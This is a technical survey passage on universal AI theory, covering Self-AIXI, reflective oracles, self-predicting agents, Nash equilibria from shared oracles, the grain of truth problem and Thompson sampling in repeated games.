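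Catt and colleagues also proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's, but the proof rests on two assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's own policy is in the class that ζ covers. Without this, ζ might never learn to predict the agent. They suggested adding the policy to the class and left the details to future work. But adding it changes ζ, which can change the agent's choices, so the policy in the class may no longer be the agent's. This problem doesn't arise for environments, because adding the mixture ξ to its own class leaves ξ unchanged.

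Reflective oracles remove this difficulty. Wyeth and colleagues let ζ be a universal predictor for the reflective class of policies, and ξ one for the reflective class of environments. A machine with O can estimate both, and therefore the expected reward for each action. It then picks the best action using one comparison query per pair of actions. Self-AIXI's policy is therefore a machine with O, so it belongs to the class that ζ covers.

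Wyeth and colleagues also correct a formula in the 2023 paper. When Self-AIXI considers an action, it should treat that action as evidence about its own policy. If the action is reckless, for example, it should predict what an agent that does such things would do next. The formula leaves out this update. They think the omission is a slip because it conflicts with the rest of the paper.

The second assumption, which concerns actions the agent rarely takes, is still needed with the oracle. Wyeth calls this assumption inscrutable and says it essentially assumes the conclusion.

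### One distribution over actions and percepts

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) merges the two mixtures into a single universal predictor for the whole sequence of actions and percepts. The resulting agent, called self-reflective AIXI, takes the action a that maximises the expected discounted reward given the history and the fact that it takes a. This is a form of evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by what one could expect after learning that one had taken them.

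If the predictor is Solomonoff's mixture, this design fails in the way Wyeth and Hutter found, because no hypothesis in the mixture describes the whole history. If the agent uses a reflective oracle O instead, its policy is a machine with access to O. When the environment is also such a machine, one hypothesis describes the whole history, and the predictions converge to the truth along the actual history.

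Wyeth shows that merging the mixtures makes little difference in this setting. The separate mixtures are ψ, a universal predictor for percepts, and ζ, a universal predictor for actions. Their product is itself a machine with O, so the joint predictor dominates it. A machine with O can also compute the joint predictor's forecasts for percepts alone and for actions alone, so ψ and ζ each dominate the corresponding forecasts, and their product dominates the joint predictor. An agent that starts with separate models can therefore approximately learn that its actions and its world are linked, and one that starts with a joint model can learn that they are not.

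Both agents can learn that their hardware changes their actions. Wyeth's example, which Samuel Alexander suggested, is a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. Suppose it misbehaves half the time in these rooms. Cleaning one gives a reward of 1 if the robot works properly and 0 if it misbehaves, while staying outside gives 0.6. The history records what the robot actually did.

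AIXI would enter the room every time and average 0.5. It correctly models the environment, where working properly brings 1 and misbehaving brings 0, but its plan wrongly assumes that it will choose to work properly once inside. AIXI never predicts its own actions, so no number of failures changes this assumption. Self-reflective AIXI predicts from its record that it will misbehave half the time, so it stays outside.

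Wyeth and Hutter had earlier proposed a variant called hardened AIXI. At each step it recalculates which actions it would have chosen in the past, so it attributes any change to them to the environment. It differs from self-reflective AIXI when a fault always swaps two actions. Hardened AIXI can learn to choose the worse action so that the fault turns it into the better one. Self-reflective AIXI chooses the action that would be best if performed, and the fault swaps it for the other. Wyeth considers self-reflective AIXI's choice acceptable because a decision theory should identify the best action for an agent that has control.

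For more ordinary faults, Wyeth argues informally that the agent's choices become nearly optimal, assuming that machines with O can compute the environment and the fault, and that every action always has at least some fixed chance of occurring. The agent learns to allow for noise that sometimes replaces its chosen action with a random one. If its choice has no effect at all, every choice is equally good.

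An agent that predicts its own actions and can read its own source code might become almost certain of what it will do. It would then have to evaluate alternatives that it considers nearly impossible. The calculation is still defined, because the predictor gives every finite history a nonzero probability, but Wyeth leaves open how the agent behaves when some of these probabilities are extremely small.

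### The swimmer who does not jump

An agent that predicts its own actions may also predict them wrongly. In an example that Wyeth credits to a researcher known as Diffractor, an agent wants to move from one island to another. It swims very well, but it would much rather stay where it is than drown. Once in the water, it could choose to swim or to sink.

Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and drowning is worth 0. AIXI plans both steps, so it jumps in and swims. An agent that plans only one step and predicts its later actions will jump only if it estimates more than a 50% chance that it will swim afterwards. If its initial estimate is 40%, it stays and never gets the evidence that would correct that estimate.

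The second assumption in the 2023 proof rules out such cases. It limits the gap between the best achievable value and the value the agent achieves. The expected gap after any action, even one the agent would not take, must be less than 1/γ times the expected gap after the agent's own action. Wyeth reads this as assuming that the agent will swim if it jumps, although it has never jumped before. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds except in exotic cases. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that the condition fails for Solomonoff mixtures and that Self-AIXI does not always converge to AIXI.

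Wyeth tried to replace the condition with a clearer one. If an agent is certain that it will keep choosing the best action, each one-step choice already accounts for good later choices, so its policy is optimal. Wyeth's theorem was meant to show that near-certainty is enough in a deterministic environment: for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that the agent is within ε of optimal if it gives probability at least 1 − δ to the true environment together with its own policy.

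Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions that its policy never takes. In the swimmer example, suppose the agent's policy is to stay. The agent is 99% sure that it follows this policy, and the other 1% consists of hypotheses in which it jumps and almost always sinks. To evaluate jumping, the agent has to condition on having jumped, which rules out the main hypothesis and leaves only the others, even if their total probability is one in a million instead of 1%. Jumping then looks nearly worthless, so the agent stays, as the main hypothesis predicted.

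A second outcome is also consistent. If the agent's policy is to jump and swim, the main hypothesis predicts this, so jumping looks worth at least 0.99 and the agent jumps. The definition of a reflective oracle does not determine which outcome should occur. Wyeth suggests that "cooperative" oracles might repair the theorem, but does not think the theorem is true as stated.

Planning further ahead is another remedy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that if agents plan more and more steps ahead as time passes, their policies become nearly optimal by their own beliefs, without the condition on untried actions. For example, a swimmer that plans two steps ahead jumps. But an agent assumes that it will control its actions for as many steps as it plans. This same assumption misled AIXI in the radioactive room. Wyeth thinks that a trade-off of this kind may be unavoidable.

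Kim and Lee instead make Self-AIXI act at random on a small fraction τ of steps. If there are A possible actions, the agent follows any given L-step plan with probability at least (τ/A)ᴸ. An agent that learns to predict what it usually does must therefore also learn what would follow from any short plan. The swimmer, for example, eventually jumps by chance, finds that it swims, and updates its forecast. Kim and Lee prove that this version of Self-AIXI eventually comes within ε of optimal, where ε depends on τ, as long as the classes of policies and environments contain the true ones.

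The guarantee can take an extremely long time to have any effect. If the agent has two actions and acts at random on one step in a thousand, its guaranteed probability of following a particular 40-step plan is only about 10⁻¹³². The guarantee also does not prevent disaster, since an agent that keeps acting at random will eventually take any fatal action that remains available. The agent is still near-optimal by the theorem's definition afterwards, because that definition compares it only with what any policy could achieve from that point on.

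Kim and Lee use the same method for an agent with no model of the environment. The agent predicts its total reward over the next several steps for each available action, and usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward. These rewards depend on what the agent does later, so the predictions refer to the agent's own policy. A reflective oracle is therefore useful even if there are no other agents in the world.

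### The reflective universal inductor

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) also describes the agent and its world with a single distribution. Each hypothesis, called a universe, is a single monotone machine that writes the agent's actions and percepts alternately on the same tape. The paper shows that such agents can use an ordinary reflective oracle, but also proposes an alternative, the reflective universal inductor.

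The inductor is a weighted mixture ρ of all universes that machines with a certain oracle can produce, and the oracle answers questions only about ρ. This definition is circular, but the paper proves that a consistent solution exists.

The main attraction of ρ is how it treats machines that stop producing output. Suppose a mixture gives equal weight to two machines, one that writes 1 and one that loops without writing anything. An ordinary reflective oracle may treat the looping machine as writing 1 with any probability, so the mixture's probability of 1 could be anything from 0.5 to 1. In ρ, the looping machine adds nothing to the probability of either bit, which brings ρ closer to Solomonoff's original mixture.

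| | Reflective oracle | Oracle for the inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a query | Any machine that uses the oracle | The mixture ρ |
| Probability lost to looping | Shared out arbitrarily | Left out |
| Agents' priors | May differ | All the same |
| Queries before each action | No limit | A finite limit |
| Planning | Endless future | A finite number of steps |

The oracle answers queries only about ρ, so an agent cannot build a comparison machine and query the oracle about it. The agent must instead estimate the values of its actions from a limited number of forecasts. The paper's agents therefore choose an action whose value is within a small margin of the best.

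The arbitrary probabilities in the older approach do little harm to prediction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* acknowledges that if the true universe is computable, forecasts based on an ordinary reflective oracle still converge to the truth, and the usual limits on total error apply. The inductor's advantage is mainly conceptual. Its oracle reports on the same predictive model the agent uses to make decisions, so the inductor is easier to compare with practical systems that learn such a model from data. The paper leaves combining the benefits of the two oracles to future work.

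### What unlimited agents leave out

All these agents have unlimited computing time, and critics object that this removes much of what makes decisions hard. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that AIXI's ideal policy maximises reward without counting the agent's own computation, and so ignores the benefit of reusing earlier results. A real agent has a limited computing budget, which it uses up by reading observations, choosing what to calculate and updating beliefs. The paper proposes measuring how many bits of extra input an agent needs to reach a given performance within such a budget. A stored result can reduce that number, but it doesn't help an agent with unlimited time, which can always work the result out again.

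Self-AIXI only partly meets this objection. It reuses past decisions through its self-model, but still computes exact averages over infinitely many policies and environments.

Nate Soares illustrated a related problem with a game in which a box holds ten prizes and lets each agent take one. An agent could crack the box open and take all ten, but only by a very long calculation, and the box destroys the prizes if it detects heat from the agent's computer. Soares argued that AIXI cannot handle this game because it does not represent itself as hardware that heats up when it calculates. Wyeth finds the example unconvincing because a practical approximation to AIXI that controlled its own calculations would learn their effects on its surroundings from experience, as it would with any other action.

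Wyeth largely agrees with the critics on the general objection. Wyeth once hoped that the theory of AIXI could address limited computation directly, but no longer thinks so. An agent with AIXI's powers does not need a calculator or a scratchpad, so the theory offers little guidance on when to use one. Wyeth also tried to design an AIXI that passes a few bits of advice to a weaker reasoner, but concluded that there was little of interest to find. Studying approximations to AIXI may be more productive. A complete theory of limited agents would have to specify something like the best possible program for a given computer, which Wyeth considers very demanding.

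Wyeth argues in defence that some problems of agents inside their worlds do not depend on computing power. For example, radiation can corrupt the actions of a fast computer as easily as those of a slow one. Even so, Wyeth sees a risk of building a "theory of nothing", since every agent in a universe with limited computation is itself limited. One could study what happens as computing power grows, but the result might depend on whether the agent's power or its environment's grows faster.

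Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify the assumption that separate agents all use the same oracle. A shared oracle is easier to accept for a single agent that predicts itself, because the agent can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment. The environment need not contain an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues expect their convergence results to hold in any environment in the reflective class, which includes every environment with computable probabilities.

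## Games between equally powerful agents

An agent with a reflective oracle chooses between two actions by asking the oracle one question about a comparison machine, which tries both actions in the agent's world. If that world contains other agents of the same kind, each agent's comparison machine contains the other agents' programs. The oracle's answers to the agents depend on one another and are consistent exactly when the agents play a Nash equilibrium.

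### Matching Pennies with two queries

In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads and action 0 be tails. A win has utility 1 and a loss has utility 0. Let m be the probability that the matcher plays heads, and n the probability that the mismatcher does.

The matcher wins with probability n if it plays heads and 1 − n if it plays tails. Its comparison machine therefore outputs 1 with probability

(n − (1 − n) + 1)/2 = n

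The mismatcher wins with probability 1 − m if it plays heads and m if it plays tails, so its comparison machine outputs 1 with probability

((1 − m) − m + 1)/2 = 1 − m

Each player asks the oracle whether its own comparison machine outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and plays the answer. So m and n are also the probabilities that the oracle answers 1 to the two queries. If the oracle is reflective, they must meet these conditions:

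- If n > 1/2, then m = 1. If n < 1/2, then m = 0.
- If m < 1/2, then n = 1. If m > 1/2, then n = 0.

If n were above 1/2, m would be 1, so n would have to be 0. If n were below 1/2, m would be 0, so n would have to be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so n is 1/2. If m were not 1/2, n would be 0 or 1, so m is also 1/2. At these values none of the conditions applies, so the answers are consistent.

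The matcher and mismatcher can consistently predict each other in this game, which deterministic players cannot do. Neither tosses a coin, because all the randomness comes from the oracle. The matcher queries the oracle about a machine that contains the mismatcher, which in turn queries it about a machine that contains the matcher. The recursion theorem makes it possible to write such circular programs, and they always halt because each player makes one query and stops.

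At a tie, the oracle can answer 1 with a probability other than 1/2. Suppose a win with tails is worth only 1/2 to the matcher. Its comparison machine then outputs 1 with probability (n − (1 − n)/2 + 1)/2, which equals 1/2 when n = 1/3. By the same reasoning as before, the only consistent answers are n = 1/3 and m = 1/2. Changing the matcher's payoffs changes the mismatcher's behaviour but not the matcher's, because each player's probabilities have to keep the other player indifferent.

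Fallenstein and colleagues compare this with an idea discussed by James Joyce and Allan Gibbard. An action is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent takes its own choice as evidence about the world. Suppose the matcher faces an opponent who predicts it accurately. If the matcher learns that it will play heads, it should expect the opponent to play tails, which makes tails look better. Heads is therefore not ratifiable, and neither is tails, but tossing a coin is.

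### The correspondence between oracles and equilibria

The same result holds for any number of players who each choose once between two actions. Let the world be a program that takes all their actions and returns an outcome, and let sᵢ be the probability that player i takes action 1. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the strategies s₁, …, sₙ form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets the reflective conditions on the n queries that the players make:

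1. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when no player gives positive probability to the worse of its two actions, given what the others do. So sᵢ must be 1 if action 1 is better for player i, must be 0 if action 0 is better, and can be anything if they are equally good.
2. Player i's comparison machine runs the other players' programs, so they act with their actual probabilities. As with a single agent, the reflective conditions therefore require the answer 1 if action 1 is better and 0 if action 0 is better, and allow any answer at a tie.
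3. Player i plays the answer, so sᵢ is the probability that the oracle answers 1. Steps 1 and 2 thus place the same conditions on the same numbers.

Every reflective oracle therefore makes these agents play an equilibrium. Conversely, if a game has rational payoffs, each of its equilibria comes from some reflective oracle. Such an oracle can be found by fixing its answers to the n queries at s₁, …, sₙ. The theorem on answers fixed in advance then gives consistent answers to all other queries. The fixed answers are consistent too, because the comparison machines make no queries except these n, and step 2 applies to them.

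Leike and colleagues extend the first half of this correspondence to endless games in which players act at every step and might not see each other's actions. Each player's program contains the rules of the game and the programs of all the players, including itself. It works out the environment that the rules and the other players create, and follows an optimal policy for it. The program can get the other players' action probabilities from the oracle without running their programs, so it halts at every step.

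The result is a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning every player responds optimally after every possible history, even one that never occurs. Leike notes that in repeated Matching Pennies, the only such equilibrium is for both players to toss a fair coin in every round.

### Which equilibrium the oracle chooses

Many games have several equilibria. Suppose two players each choose A or B. Each receives 1 if both choose A, 1/2 if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ.

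| Equilibrium | Each player's probability of A | Expected payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 1 | 1 |
| Both choose B | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both randomise | 1/3 | 1/3 |

For each row, there is a reflective oracle that produces it, and the definition does not favour the first row. One can object that the oracle chooses an equilibrium for the players, so they do not reason their way to one. Classical game theory does not determine which equilibrium players will reach either. But reflective oracles were meant to explain how players could predict each other, and here part of the explanation is a shared coordination device.

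The oracle works only if both players use the same one. Suppose the first player has an oracle that would lead both to choose A if they shared it, and the second has one that would lead both to choose B. The first then chooses A, the second chooses B, and both get nothing. Each oracle gives correct answers about machines that use it but wrong answers about the opponent, who uses a different one. Wyeth and colleagues speculate that a shared oracle might be a reasonable model for members of a common culture, or for parts of a single mind.

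In 2017 Scott Garrabrant and others proposed "cooperative" oracles as a way to choose among equilibria. They give each machine a utility function and select a reflective oracle that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other reflective oracle would be better for some machine and worse for none. In the game above, considered on its own, this rule selects the first row.

The agents described so far defect in a prisoner's dilemma under every reflective oracle, because defecting is better for each of them whatever the other does. But a better oracle can help programs whose behaviour depends on which reflective oracle they use. Suppose each player cooperates with exactly the probability that the oracle gives for the other's cooperation. Any shared probability p is then consistent. With the payoffs from the program games above, each player's expected payoff is 1 + 2p, which rises from 1 under mutual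 defection to 3 under mutual cooperation, so a Pareto optimal oracle sets p to 1.

The proposal has two problems. First, if the players prefer different equilibria, both equilibria can be Pareto optimal, and the rule does not select one. Second, if the utility functions of all machines count, almost any change that raises one machine's utility lowers another's, so nearly every reflective oracle would be Pareto optimal. The definition therefore has to limit whose preferences count towards which answers.

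### The grain of truth problem

Players might instead reach an equilibrium by learning. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this in 1993 for games that repeat forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's actions after each round, and starts with a prior over the others' strategies. In every round it plays a best response to its current beliefs.

Kalai and Lehrer proved that play approaches that of an ε-Nash equilibrium if each player responds optimally to a prior that contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually follow. Each player's forecasts of actual play then converge to the correct probabilities, and optimal responses to nearly correct forecasts are close to equilibrium.

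The condition is hard to meet because the other players are also responding optimally to their beliefs. The class of strategies that the priors cover must therefore contain the best responses to priors over that class. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class with this property. A class that contains only the strategies of one equilibrium has this property, but leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all strategies is too large because no prior can give positive weight to each of uncountably many strategies.

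Leike and colleagues illustrate the problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3/4 per round if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. The class consists of "grim trigger" strategies g₁, g₂, g₃, … and g∞. Strategy gₜ cooperates at first, then defects forever starting in round t or in the round after the opponent first defects, whichever comes sooner. Strategy g∞ never defects first.

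Suppose a player believes that its opponent follows a grim trigger strategy. Once either of them has defected, the opponent will defect forever, so the player should do the same. Until then, the player only has to decide when to defect first, if at all, so any plan it chooses is also a grim trigger strategy. For example, a reasonably patient player who is certain that it faces g₁₀ does best with g₉, which defects one round earlier. Whatever their priors, two such players either cooperate forever or both end up defecting forever.

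The class loses this property if we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Suppose a player with discount factor 0.9 gives probability 0.8 to g₁, which always defects, and 0.2 to tit for tat. Its best plan is to defect in round 1 and observe the opponent's move:

- If the opponent defected, it is g₁, and the player keeps defecting.
- If the opponent cooperated, it is tit for tat. The player cooperates from then on, loses one round to retaliation and then enjoys mutual cooperation.

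This plan has a value of about 0.34, while the best strategy in the class has a value of 0.33. The plan isn't a grim trigger strategy, because it can return to cooperation after a defection, and it isn't tit for tat, because it defects first. Giving the other strategies in the class tiny positive weights would not change this. We could add the plan to the class, but then players would also need best responses to it, and those might also be outside the class.

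### How the reflective class solves the problem

The reflective class of policies contains every policy that a machine with a fixed reflective oracle O can follow. It includes all the grim trigger strategies, tit for tat and every other computable strategy. Wyeth and colleagues show that it also contains the best responses it needs:

1. The class contains a universal predictor ζ that dominates every policy in it. A player can use ζ as its belief about each opponent.
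2. A machine with O can combine ζ with the rules of the game and estimate the probabilities of the resulting environment.
3. Another machine with O can follow an optimal policy for that environment. This policy is a best response to ζ, and it belongs to the class.

Since ζ dominates the whole class, it gives these best responses a grain of truth. A player does not need to form beliefs about its opponent's beliefs, because the opponent's policy is just another machine with access to O, whatever reasoning produced it.

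Nachbar had proved that no class of strategies can meet four conditions at once in a family of repeated games that includes Matching Pennies:

- *Learnability*: each player learns to predict the other.
- *Caution and symmetry*: the class is closed under simple changes, such as swapping the names of two actions.
- *Purity*: there is a fixed ε > 0 such that, for every randomised strategy in the class, some deterministic strategy in the class only ever takes actions to which the randomised one gives probability above ε.
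- *Consistency*: each player always has an ε-best response in the class.

Roughly, the conflict arises because purity gives a deterministic version of a player's best response. Swapping the actions of this version produces an opponent that beats it in every round. The player should learn to predict this opponent, but then its response would no longer be the best one.

The reflective class meets the other three conditions but not purity. To show that purity fails, Leike numbers the oracle machines T₁, T₂, T₃, … and defines a strategy that, at step t, asks the oracle whether Tₜ would play heads with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite. If Tₜ is a deterministic strategy, the oracle's answer is certain, so the new strategy gives probability 0 to the action that Tₜ takes at step t. This means no deterministic strategy in the class can follow it for ever. The new strategy is also one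 of the machines on the list, and when it reaches its own number it behaves like the liar machine and randomises.

Foster and Young's impossibility theorem concerns players whose payoffs include small random amounts drawn from a continuous range. In Matching Pennies, a player that responds optimally randomises only if heads and tails have equal value to it. With random payoffs this has probability 0, so each player chooses heads or tails without randomising. If they could predict each other, the player about to lose would switch.

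Leike gives two reasons why this theorem does not contradict the positive results. First, the class is countable, so it cannot cover payoffs shifted by arbitrary real numbers. Second, the oracle can create exact ties. The predictor ζ includes machines that may never halt, and the oracle's free choices in completing them affect ζ's forecasts. For instance, if a win is worth 1.01 to the matcher with heads and 1 with tails, its two actions tie when it forecasts heads with probability 1/2.01, or about 0.4975.

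The second reason is not enough without the first. If the player cares only about the next round, the single probability that ζ gives heads after any one history produces a tie for only one ratio of payoffs. There are countably many finite histories, so the oracle can create ties for only countably many ratios. The solution therefore has to exclude almost all real-valued payoffs. This restriction is natural for players that are programs, but less convincing for players whose payoffs vary continuously.

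### Convergence when the players know the game

Wyeth and colleagues use the reflective class to meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. Suppose a game with computable payoffs repeats forever, and each player uses ζ as its belief about every opponent and follows an optimal policy from the reflective class. Then for every ε > 0, with probability 1 there is a time after which the probabilities of future play are close to those in some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

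Players may randomise even though nothing requires them to. A Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response, but that response may lie outside the reflective class. Players in the class let the oracle break ties, and it may do so at random. In Matching Pennies, players who care mostly about the next round end up choosing heads with probability close to 1/2. For more patient players, a biased choice in one round matters less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a player who is certain to play heads in one round gives its opponent an advantage of only 0.005 in total value, so the theorem rules this out only when ε is below 0.005.

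This theorem corrects the earlier account. Leike and colleagues stated in 2016 that convergence follows immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's result, but they did not prove it or explicitly construct the class of policies. They also wrote that every player must know that the others are Bayesian, which Wyeth and colleagues point out is unnecessary. A player needs to know the rules of the game and have a prior that covers whatever the others do, but it need not assume that they are rational, and knowing their payoffs would not help it.

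### How dogmatic priors prevent convergence

In an unknown game, an agent has to learn the rules as well as the other players' behaviour. Its prior covers the whole reflective class of environments, and it may not know that other players exist. The true environment still has positive weight, because a machine with O can simulate the game and the other players together. But Leike and colleagues show that this grain of truth is no longer enough.

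Their counterexample uses the dogmatic priors that can trap AIXI in a poor policy. For a given policy π, we can build such a prior as follows:

1. For each environment ν, define a threatening twin. The twin behaves exactly like ν as long as the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever after the first departure.
2. Start with any prior over the class. Multiply all its weights by 0.01, and distribute the remaining 0.99 among the twins in proportion to the original weights.
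3. As long as the agent follows π, an environment and its twin predict the same percepts. No evidence can therefore change the ratio of 99 to 1 between the twins and the originals.
4. The agent expects at most 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 from departing. It will follow π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

Now let two Bayesian agents play Matching Pennies without knowing the game. The matcher's prior protects the policy "heads, heads, tails", repeated forever, and the mismatcher's prior protects "always heads". The matcher wins two rounds in three, so their average rewards are 2/3 and 1/3. Each agent's forecast for its own policy converges to about the right value, which is far above 0.01, so neither ever departs. (If an early forecast is lower than 0.01, a smaller number than 0.01 in the construction solves the problem.)

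This is far from an equilibrium. The matcher could win every round by always playing heads, and the mismatcher could win every round by playing the opposite of the matcher's pattern. Both agents could learn to predict their percepts, but neither risks acting on that knowledge. Agents that knew they were playing Matching Pennies would not have this problem, since no move in that game leads to permanent punishment.

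### How Thompson sampling restores convergence

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, makes an agent explore by letting it act on one hypothesis at a time. In the version that Leike and colleagues use, the agent repeats three steps:

1. It draws an environment at random from its posterior, so that an environment with posterior weight 0.01 has a 1% chance.
2. It follows an optimal policy for that environment until only a small fraction of the remaining discount weight is left. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a fraction of 1%, this takes 44 steps.
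3. It updates its posterior and draws again. The fraction shrinks towards zero over time, so the agent tests its hypotheses over longer and longer periods.

Suppose the mismatcher in the example uses Thompson sampling with its dogmatic prior. A Bayesian agent averages over all its hypotheses, so the 1% of its prior on hypotheses without threats never changes its choice. The Thompson sampler draws one of these hypotheses about once in a hundred draws and acts on it. Once it has learned the matcher's pattern, most of those draws will lead it to exploit the pattern. The first win after it departs from "always heads" then refutes all the threatening twins at once.

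The agent has to follow each hypothesis for many steps because some benefits appear only at the end of a long plan. If it drew a new environment at every step, and only 1% of draws favoured a particular 44-step plan, its chance of drawing such an environment 44 times in a row would be about 10⁻⁸⁸.

Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean. This means that in every environment in the class, the expected gap between the best achievable value and the agent's own value shrinks to zero. The result for games follows from this result for single agents:

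1. For each player, the game and the other players together form one environment in the reflective class, as long as their policies are machines with O.
2. Each player is asymptotically optimal in its own environment, so its expected gap shrinks to zero.
3. The gap is never negative, so a small average makes a large gap unlikely. If the expected gap is 0.001, for example, the chance of a gap above 0.1 is at most 1%.

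So for every ε > 0, the probability that each player's policy is an ε-best response converges to 1.

The first step requires that machines with O can follow Thompson sampling as a policy. Wyeth and colleagues prove this for prior weights that are estimable and sum to 1. As with rejection sampling, these conditions exclude the usual weights 2^(−K(ν)). The oracle could complete each weight separately, but the completed weights might not sum to 1.

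With suitable weights and a limit-computable oracle, the players' policies are limit computable and converge in this sense in every computable game. The players can have different discount functions and draw new environments at different times.

In Matching Pennies, a player can always average 1/2 by tossing a coin, so each Thompson sampler's value is eventually at least 1/2 − ε with high probability. The two values sum to 1, so neither can then be much above 1/2. Leike concludes that both players eventually randomise almost equally between heads and tails most of the time, because otherwise one could exploit the other.

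This form of convergence is weaker than the one for known games. The probability of a poor response shrinks over time, but poor responses may never stop entirely. Leike also expects that no useful bound on the speed of convergence is possible for such a large class of environments.

The players do not necessarily reach a good equilibrium. Leike points out that two Thompson samplers may end up defecting forever in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, depending on their priors and on chance. Exploration can cause this, because if a player tries defecting against a grim trigger strategy, the opponent never cooperates again. Permanent defection is then the player's best response, so it counts as optimal, even though by experimenting the player gave up most of the reward it could have had.

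### Situations that never arise

Learning agents correct their forecasts only where they have experience. Suppose one company has a single chance, at the first step, to enter another's market. If it enters, the second company must either share the market or start a price war that would ruin both. The second company wrongly believes that sharing would leave it with nothing, so its policy is to start a price war. If the first company stays out, the second never finds out that its policy is a mistake, however long the two interact in other ways.

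Both companies can still respond optimally to everything that happens, which is all an ε-Nash equilibrium requires. A subgame perfect equilibrium would also require the second company to have a good response to entry. Agents that know the rules and each other's programs can achieve this, because they can work out the consequences of moves that nobody makes. Leike and colleagues consider the weaker result unavoidable for agents that start without knowing their environment, since they cannot learn about parts of it they never interact with.
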